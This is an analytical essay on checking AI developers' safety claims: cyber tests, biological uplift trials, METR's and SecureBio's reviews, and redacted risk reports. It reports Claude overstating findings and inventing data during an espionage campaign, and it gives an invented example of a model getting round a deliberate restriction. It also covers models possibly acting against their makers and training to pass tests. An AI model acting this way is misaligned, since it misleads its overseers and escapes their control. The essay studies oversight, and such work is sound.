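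AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a later test in which a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The 95% interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes and 31% to 83% for six, so the improvement on The Last Ones, taken alone, could be chance. The completions of Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, make a real improvement more likely.

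The test confirms that Mythos Preview can carry out a long attack without a person directing each step. However, AISI gave the model a foothold inside a network that had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it says it can't be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system. AISI also didn't check Anthropic's count of previously unknown flaws or its claim that a public release would have been too dangerous. GPT-5.5 matched the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April, and sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's launch had caused no cyber catastrophe.

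Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) clarifies the dispute by separating finding flaws from building exploits for them, two skills that Anthropic had announced together. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-building, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had shown the two models level because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests that were close to saturation.

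The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 major organisations, the number of high and critical flaws published in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and one was a real security flaw of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the model found flaws better than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

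Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was more accurate at picking out the flaws that mattered. That seems the fairest reading of the public evidence. Schneier was right to doubt the claim about finding flaws, but his flat denial went beyond what anyone outside the developer could show.

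### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

A claim about what an attacker did with a model is harder to check than a claim about a software flaw, because much of the evidence is in the developer's logs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic said Claude had carried out most of the operation with little human direction.

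Security researchers complained that the report lacked technical indicators, such as the internet addresses, domain names and malicious files that the intruders had used. Defenders search their own records for these traces to see whether the same group has attacked them. Other investigators use them to check whether the attribution to a particular group is plausible. Without them, readers had to trust Anthropic on who the attackers were, what they had achieved and how much of the work Claude had done.

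Anthropic may have had reasons to withhold some indicators, since publishing them shows attackers which of their tools investigators have found, and some details could identify victims. These reasons are weaker than the reason for hiding an unrepaired flaw, because security companies routinely publish indicators to help defenders. Anthropic could also have given the indicators to a government agency or another security firm and published its attestation.

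AISI's later tests make the story more plausible without confirming it. Opus 4.6, released about three months after the report, could complete half the steps of a simulated attack on an undefended network, so an earlier Claude model could probably have done much of the work in a real campaign. But a simulation can't show who directed the 2025 operation or whether it succeeded. Anthropic itself reported that Claude sometimes overstated its findings and invented data during the campaign, so any estimate of how much the AI accomplished should be treated with caution.

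The report could still have understated the wider danger, because a developer can describe only the campaigns it detects.

### Biological uplift

The 2025 precautionary decisions on Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent raise the same suspicion, because readers could not see some of the evidence behind them.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a much more direct test, the 153-participant laboratory trial that Musheno cites. All the participants were novices, and only some of them worked with AI models. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. A later estimate from the trial suggested that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but with a wide margin of uncertainty.

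If the groups were nearly equal in size, those percentages mean four people with AI and five without completed the sequence. With numbers this small, an approximate 95% interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the completion rate by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. The trial found no benefit on its main measure, but it was too small to rule out a substantial one.

The trial therefore doesn't undercut the decisions of 2025, which rested on the claim that the companies could not rule out serious help. They still couldn't have ruled it out with these results, which came out months after they had to decide. CB-1 also concerns people with some technical training, who might make better use of a model's advice than novices would.

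The trial is evidence against the stronger claim that a mid-2025 model could readily take a novice through the laboratory work, since about 95% of the people who had AI did not finish. Anthropic's uplift trial for Opus 4 doesn't contradict this, because it graded written plans. A developer overstates the danger if it presents a score for written plans as a measure of how many more people could make a weapon.

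The choice of statistical method can also make a model look safer. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan examines an earlier OpenAI study of whether GPT-4 helped people plan biological weapons. OpenAI divided the work into five stages. With GPT-4, students did better at three stages and experts did better at all five. OpenAI reported no statistically significant effect because it used a correction that treats the stages as five unrelated tests and requires much stronger evidence for each. Chan argues that the stages were parts of one task, and that the combined improvement was significant for people who already had some expertise.

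Chan's method is reasonable for a single task, but an analyst who chooses how to combine results after seeing them can also produce a misleading answer. He could make his argument only because OpenAI published results for the separate stages. If it had published only its conclusion, outsiders could not have known that a different analysis gave a different result.

### Would partners and government testers expose a bluff?

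thezvi thinks so. He took Anthropic's word about Mythos Preview because the company had shown a number of real flaws and had the cooperation of the world's largest technology and security firms. If the abilities weren't real, he argues, the project would "quickly and obviously backfire". Anthropic was also giving up sales by keeping the model from the public.

Testing by outsiders is strong evidence against an outright bluff. Partners ran the model on their own code, where they could tell whether a flaw was genuine. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. AISI could have reported a poor result without harming itself.

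The argument is weaker against exaggeration. Mozilla knows how many flaws it fixed, but the comparison with Opus 4.6 may partly reflect how hard it searched each time. A partner can't check what Anthropic says about another company's software. Partners also get early access to the model and free use of it, which gives them some reason not to disagree publicly with Anthropic. This doesn't mean they lied, and Stenberg's account shows that an unimpressed maintainer could speak freely. But a severity rating one step too high doesn't make a project collapse, and the public could see how often maintainers disagreed with Claude's ratings only after months of outside checking.

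Mozilla can test attacks on its own browser, Firefox, and then repair it, but nobody can safely test whether a model's plan for a biological weapon would work. A false claim of biological danger could therefore go undetected much longer than a false claim about Firefox.

### When both complaints are right

Both complaints can be true, because a developer can be more honest about some claims than others. A document like the April account of Mythos Preview contains many claims, and some can overstate the danger while others understate it. Carlini and colleagues probably overstated how severe many of the flaws were, but they were frank about the model's limits, such as its failure to break into Linux systems remotely despite several thousand scans. They also called the flaws they discussed a lower bound on what the model would find, and AISI's results for the newer version suggest that the April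 tests did understate what Mythos Preview would soon be able to do.

The same account was also too reassuring about who could use the model. It said Anthropic was releasing Mythos Preview to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, but the contractors who had exploited a flaw to get an API key could also use it that spring. A reader who dismissed the announcement as marketing would have been partly right about the severity ratings, but would have had no reason to ask who else had access.

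## What can a reviewer who sees the full version add?

Readers of a public report usually can't tell whether a developer has understated or exaggerated a risk, because the answer depends on material they can't see. A reviewer who has seen that material can say publicly whether it supports the developer's claim, without revealing what it contains. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lets a developer withhold some hazardous details if the developer's report includes such a statement (an attestation) about those details.

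How much readers learn from an attestation depends on its wording. Suppose a company reports that experts found serious errors in a model's plans for a biological weapon, but withholds the transcripts. If it adds only that "an independent specialist reviewed our testing", readers learn almost nothing, since the specialist may have read two pages and disagreed with them. They would learn more if the specialist wrote under her own name that she had read all 30 transcripts and the graders' notes, that she expects the errors would stop most trained biologists, and that the withheld text contains no evidence to the contrary. Readers still wouldn't know what the errors were, but they would know what she read and which claim she supports, and they could hold her accountable if she turned out to be wrong.

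METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their makers' intentions. METR states at the start that, except where the report notes otherwise, the four companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A reader can rely on this statement to follow METR's own reasoning. It is less useful to someone who would weigh the evidence differently, because a passage that METR found unimportant might matter to them.

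### When Anthropic has to bring in a reviewer

Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy sets out rules for outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic calls this review an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. The company commits to working towards comprehensive public reviews, but the policy requires a full review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

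A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has passed the threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is passed if models can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In August 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic said that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. thezvi adds that the company did not think its models could replace its research staff, and he agrees. By Anthropic's own assessment, then, no model counted as highly capable, so the company did not have to commission a review, however much of the August report it redacted.

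Passing a weapons threshold doesn't make review compulsory. Anthropic could decide that a model had reached CB-2 and redact most of the chapter on biological weapons without having to get a review, as long as the model fell short of automating research. Yet a weapons chapter is where the company has the best reasons to redact heavily and where readers most need a reviewer to read the full text.

The second condition is a sensible test, but outsiders can't apply it. Anthropic calls a report significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. Applying the test requires knowing what the company removed, so Anthropic leaves the judgment to its chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board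 or its Long-Term Benefit Trust. It notes that the employees who receive the full report can object.

The Trust can also request a review of a whole report or of particular sections. It had not requested one when the August report came out, and thezvi thinks it should do so for the next report at the latest. Outsiders might not hear of a later request, because the policy allows the review to be private.

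Anthropic sets conditions on who may do a compulsory or requested review. Reviewers need experience with tests of dangerous capabilities and must know how such tests can mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, which in Anthropic's view rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on work for AI developers. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

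Each section of the report must go to at least one reviewer. Anthropic may withhold material only if the law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would forfeit the legal right to keep it confidential, so fear of a leak is not a sufficient reason. This gives a reviewer a strong claim to the report's full text but a weaker claim to the evidence behind it, since Anthropic says only that it expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions. For the biological chapters, the expert transcripts may matter more than any redacted sentence.

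The reviewer then assesses whether the report gives enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. The policy adds four questions about the redactions:

- **Scope**: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much of it?
- **Justification**: does the reviewer agree with the reasons that the company gave in public?
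- **Balance**: do the removals strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality**: do any of the removals bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

Most public readers would want to know whether the redactions are material, but Anthropic asks only whether they bear on a reviewer's disagreements with the report. A reviewer who accepts every claim could truthfully answer no even if the whole case depended on a withheld passage. A better question would be whether a reader could reach the report's conclusion without the missing text. The reviewer could answer that in a sentence without revealing what was withheld.

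Reviewers usually receive the report too late to influence a decision to continue development or deployment, though they can criticise that decision. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, Anthropic sends it to the board and the Trust, and sends it to reviewers within a week of that. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust start.

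Reviewers must protect confidential information, such as a model's architecture, size or cost, but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

### What METR found behind "very low"

METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what an outsider can learn from the material behind a public claim. In that section, which takes up about five of the report's 104 pages, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models carry a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the company based this conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

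Anthropic gave METR a supplementary document that included an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI progress, the survey questions, and details of how it had followed up on the answers. METR could discuss these with Anthropic staff in a joint chat channel and also drew on private material from an earlier review.

The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance of under 50%. As METR points out, that answer on its own is consistent with any chance from 0% to 50%, a range too wide to support a rating of "very low".

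Five of the 16 participants had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic disclosed this in the Opus 4.6 system card and explained that, when it followed up, these people had been judging a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. It thought the person "was clearly answering something different", which may be true. METR's more accurate version is that, after follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer. Nobody outside the company could have found this error from the public text.

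Another weakness of the follow-up was that Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. Suppose four of the 16 had misread the question, and two answered too high and two too low. Asking only those with high answers would correct the first two mistakes and leave the other two. METR also worried that staff might find it harder to stand by an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the exchanges.

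The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers too. Staff read in its opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model required ASL-4, the level above ASL-3. The crucial question was in a table about abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that staff could give well-calibrated answers, because software developers in its own controlled trials had judged the effect of AI on their work poorly.

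Sixteen people is a small sample even for a well-worded survey. If the fifteen who answered were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, their agreement would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 18% of all the researchers disagreeing. METR considered the sample size a minor issue and the lack of a lower answer a significant one. It suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely" (below 1%) or letting people give any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, more neutral wording, and a description of how long each person had used the model.

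A careful reader of the public version could have raised some of METR's objections. METR argued that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it, for example by writing all the code and running and analysing all the experiments while people chose only the direction. It also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly for its assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

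METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report, namely its own tests of Opus 4.6 and several months of public use without a credible account of the model automating any dangerous field of science. The private information, in particular some examples of the model's mistakes and further analysis of how staff used it, also suggested lower risk, but METR did not find it sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the evidence in the original report.

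In this case, full access showed that Anthropic's survey supported the rating less well than the public summary suggested. The rating was still probably right, and the full version revealed no hidden danger. Some of the private evidence would have helped Anthropic's case, so the finding also fits neither of the simple accounts of withholding.

### The limits on METR's review

METR worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic removed nothing. It could have removed sensitive information, but METR could then have disclosed that it had done so. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review.

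A veto is a more serious limit than a right to redact, because it can prevent readers from knowing that a critical review exists. The publication of this review shows that Anthropic tolerated criticism here, but it doesn't show how the company would treat a worse verdict. Anthropic reduced the problem by letting METR say publicly that it was doing the review, so people could have asked questions if nothing had appeared. METR intends to move towards agreements that let a developer redact but not veto.

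METR also did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the survey questions, the internal tests and the monitoring results out of the report. Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any redactions in the section. This shows a gap in the policy's definition of "significantly redacted". Readers couldn't properly assess an argument based on a survey without seeing its questions, but Anthropic hadn't redacted the questions, because it had never included them in the section.

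Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal group, the Stress-Testing Team, all the text it had redacted from a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. METR (2025) found that the public version marked the redactions accurately and that the stated reasons justified them on balance. But METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and warned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game the review.

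METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on Opus 4.6, which METR again saw unredacted. METR thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. In the March version of that review, METR (2026) assessed the redactions on four criteria, the first of which was their scope. In these reviews, METR answers, for different reports, a question that the review of the automated-research section left open.

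METR published two versions of its review of the automated-research section, which are easy to confuse. METR recommends the original, which assesses the report as it stood on 27 April and lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the count and add the missing word "modest" to its description of the survey question. METR therefore states in the summary that it had no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and gives the assumption in a footnote.

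METR's review took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April. During that time, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that neither the report's section nor the review covered. By the time METR finished, its review no longer applied to the company's strongest model, though a slow review can still improve the next report.

### Reviewing an argument and testing a model

METR left the review of the two sections on chemical and biological weapons to others. It acknowledged that it lacked the expertise to compare AI research with those fields, and that those sections might show the risk there to be very low.

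SecureBio, which works on biological risks, reviewed one of Anthropic's recent risk reports. Its review describes how an outside assessor can draw public conclusions about a model's danger if the developer shares all the private data behind its rating and answers follow-up questions. Claude Mythos 5.1 had no such published assessment.

A specialist is harder to replace here than in METR's review, where any reader could see the problem with the survey's lowest answer once METR had printed it. Nobody can print the transcript of an expert's attempt to plan a biological attack, so public readers will always have to rely on a specialist's account. The specialist can help by stating how many sessions they read, whether they spoke to the experts, and whether any expert disagreed with the developer's interpretation.

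SecureBio also tests models itself, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester creates new evidence instead of reviewing what the developer has collected. New evidence can make a large difference to a verdict, as it did for Opus 4.6, where METR's own test results helped persuade it of a conclusion that the company's survey could not support.

SecureBio has published the principles it follows in every assessment. Many come from AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it received for each test, and its public report has to say if its access was too limited to assess something relevant. Readers can then tell whether the model was unable to do a task or the version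 tested refused to do it.

The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but it has no authority to remove results in order to hide poor performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio also redacts hazardous material itself, using a fixed set of dangerous biological topics or consulting specialists in universities, civil society and government. SecureBio then says whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions, which is broader and more useful than the materiality question in Anthropic's policy.

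Even under these rules, a company might sincerely regard an unfavourable detail, such as the number of attempts its safeguards withstood, as confidential. SecureBio would then have to decide whether the company was protecting a business secret or its reputation.

SecureBio asks companies to cover the costs of testing for some work and accepts no funding for other work. It discloses which arrangement applied and never lets payment depend on the results, which is a reasonable protection against a developer buying a favourable answer. Even an unpaid tester may want to be invited back, though, because it can't test a model before release without the developer's cooperation.

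A tester also has to prevent the developer from training its model to pass the test. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares the model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. A much higher score on tasks that outsiders had seen would suggest that the model had learned the answers. When SecureBio runs tests privately for developers, it doesn't share solutions, and it reports only overall statistics so that developers can't work on the particular tasks their models failed. Withholding the detailed results from the developer makes the published score more trustworthy.

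Model tests can't replace a review of the company's systems. A tester with a special account can learn what a model can do, but could not discover that contractors were using it with the biological classifiers switched off.

### The incident that Anthropic removed in full

Anthropic redacted one entire incident from its August 2026 risk report. Public readers know something of the incident's importance from Claude Mythos 5's review of the draft. Anthropic had asked the model whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, and began with Claude acknowledging its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models.

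Claude judged the incident to be among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models were aligned. It argued that the company could have published an abstracted version, and that the public record was "poorer for its absence". An abstracted version describes what happened in general terms, without the sensitive details. An invented example might read: "During an internal coding task, a model got around a restriction that it knew to be deliberate. A monitor detected this two hours later. We have withheld the name of the system and the method." That paragraph would give an attacker little, but would tell a reader what kind of behaviour had occurred, whether it was an accident, and how long it went unnoticed.

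A publishable version isn't always possible, because even a general description of an incident might identify the single customer involved or expose an unrepaired weakness. Without the full version, outsiders can't tell whether Claude underestimated that risk or Anthropic was too cautious.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. The third criticism was about the redaction. Anthropic accepted it too, but published the report with the incident still missing.

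The missing incident could plausibly affect how a reader interprets the misalignment rating. Claude disclosed that the decision to raise the rating from very low to low "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. When informed people disagree about a rating, one very informative incident might move a reader either way. thezvi viewed the report favourably on the condition that the redacted material didn't change things much, and noted that this incident might be worse than those Anthropic had described.

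Claude had much wider access than METR. METR read documents that Anthropic had prepared and asked questions about them, whereas Claude could compare the draft with what staff had written at the time. A reviewer who can search old messages may find a failure that nobody thought to put in the supplementary document. Claude's search took 24 minutes. No human could read as much in that time, but such a short search may have missed a great deal.

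Its independence was far weaker. Anthropic trained the model, chose the question, controlled the records and decided whether to publish the answer. The section under review was about whether Claude models might secretly act against the company's intentions. A model that did so would have reason to approve a reassuring account, so Claude's praise for the section is weak evidence. Its criticisms deserve more weight, mainly because Anthropic could check them against the same records and accepted them as fair.

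An outside reviewer could perhaps combine this speed with more independence by using a model to search the company's records. The reviewer would write the questions and read the original messages the model finds. This would expose private information about staff and customers, so the company might reasonably limit the search. Even a limited search would let the reviewer look for evidence that the report's drafters hadn't selected.

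### How the reviewers compare

The table compares these reviewers with one who meets the conditions in Anthropic's policy.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Freedom to publish | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, on automated research | Private documents and answers; only summaries of the survey follow-ups | Outside organisation under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic could redact or veto, but did neither | AI capabilities and their measurement; not weapons |
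| METR, on agents inside four companies | Internal models, with their written reasoning; private evidence | Outside organisation | Companies approved which private evidence it disclosed, but had no editorial control | AI agents |
| SecureBio, when testing models | Versions before release; asks for one without safeguards | Outside organisation; companies sometimes cover costs | Publishes its own reports; developers can't remove results to hide bad findings | Biosecurity |
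| Claude Mythos 5, on misalignment | Internal messages, documents and code | Made by the company under review | Anthropic decided, and published the criticisms | General-purpose model |
| Reviewer under Anthropic's section 3.6 | Full report, apart from legal limits; some follow-up questions | No financial interest or close personal ties | Anything except confidential information | Tests of dangerous capabilities |

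Reviewers who see more confidential material tend to be less free to publish what they find. SecureBio can insist on publishing its findings partly because they come from its own tests, so it has fewer of the developer's secrets to protect. A reviewer who reads internal messages could reveal much more, so the company will want more control over what they write. The exercise with four companies offers a workable compromise. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then approved the private evidence that could appear in the public report, but they had no say over METR's conclusions.

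METR also ran its own survey between February and April 2026, asking 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers how they used AI tools at work. The questions weren't the same as Anthropic's, and METR's doubts about people's ability to judge AI's effects apply to its own survey too. But a reviewer who writes the questions can at least avoid the leading wording and missing answers that METR found in Anthropic's survey.

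Expertise is the hardest of the four to find in one organisation. Anthropic's policy allows it to divide a report among several reviewers, which makes sense when one section concerns viruses and another concerns automated research. But then nobody may examine how the subjects affect each other. A biologist might confirm that the classifiers recognise dangerous questions about viruses without asking whether they run on all the company's traffic, and a software specialist might see a setting that switches them off without realising how much depends on it. At least one reviewer therefore needs to read the whole report and be able to question the company about all of it.
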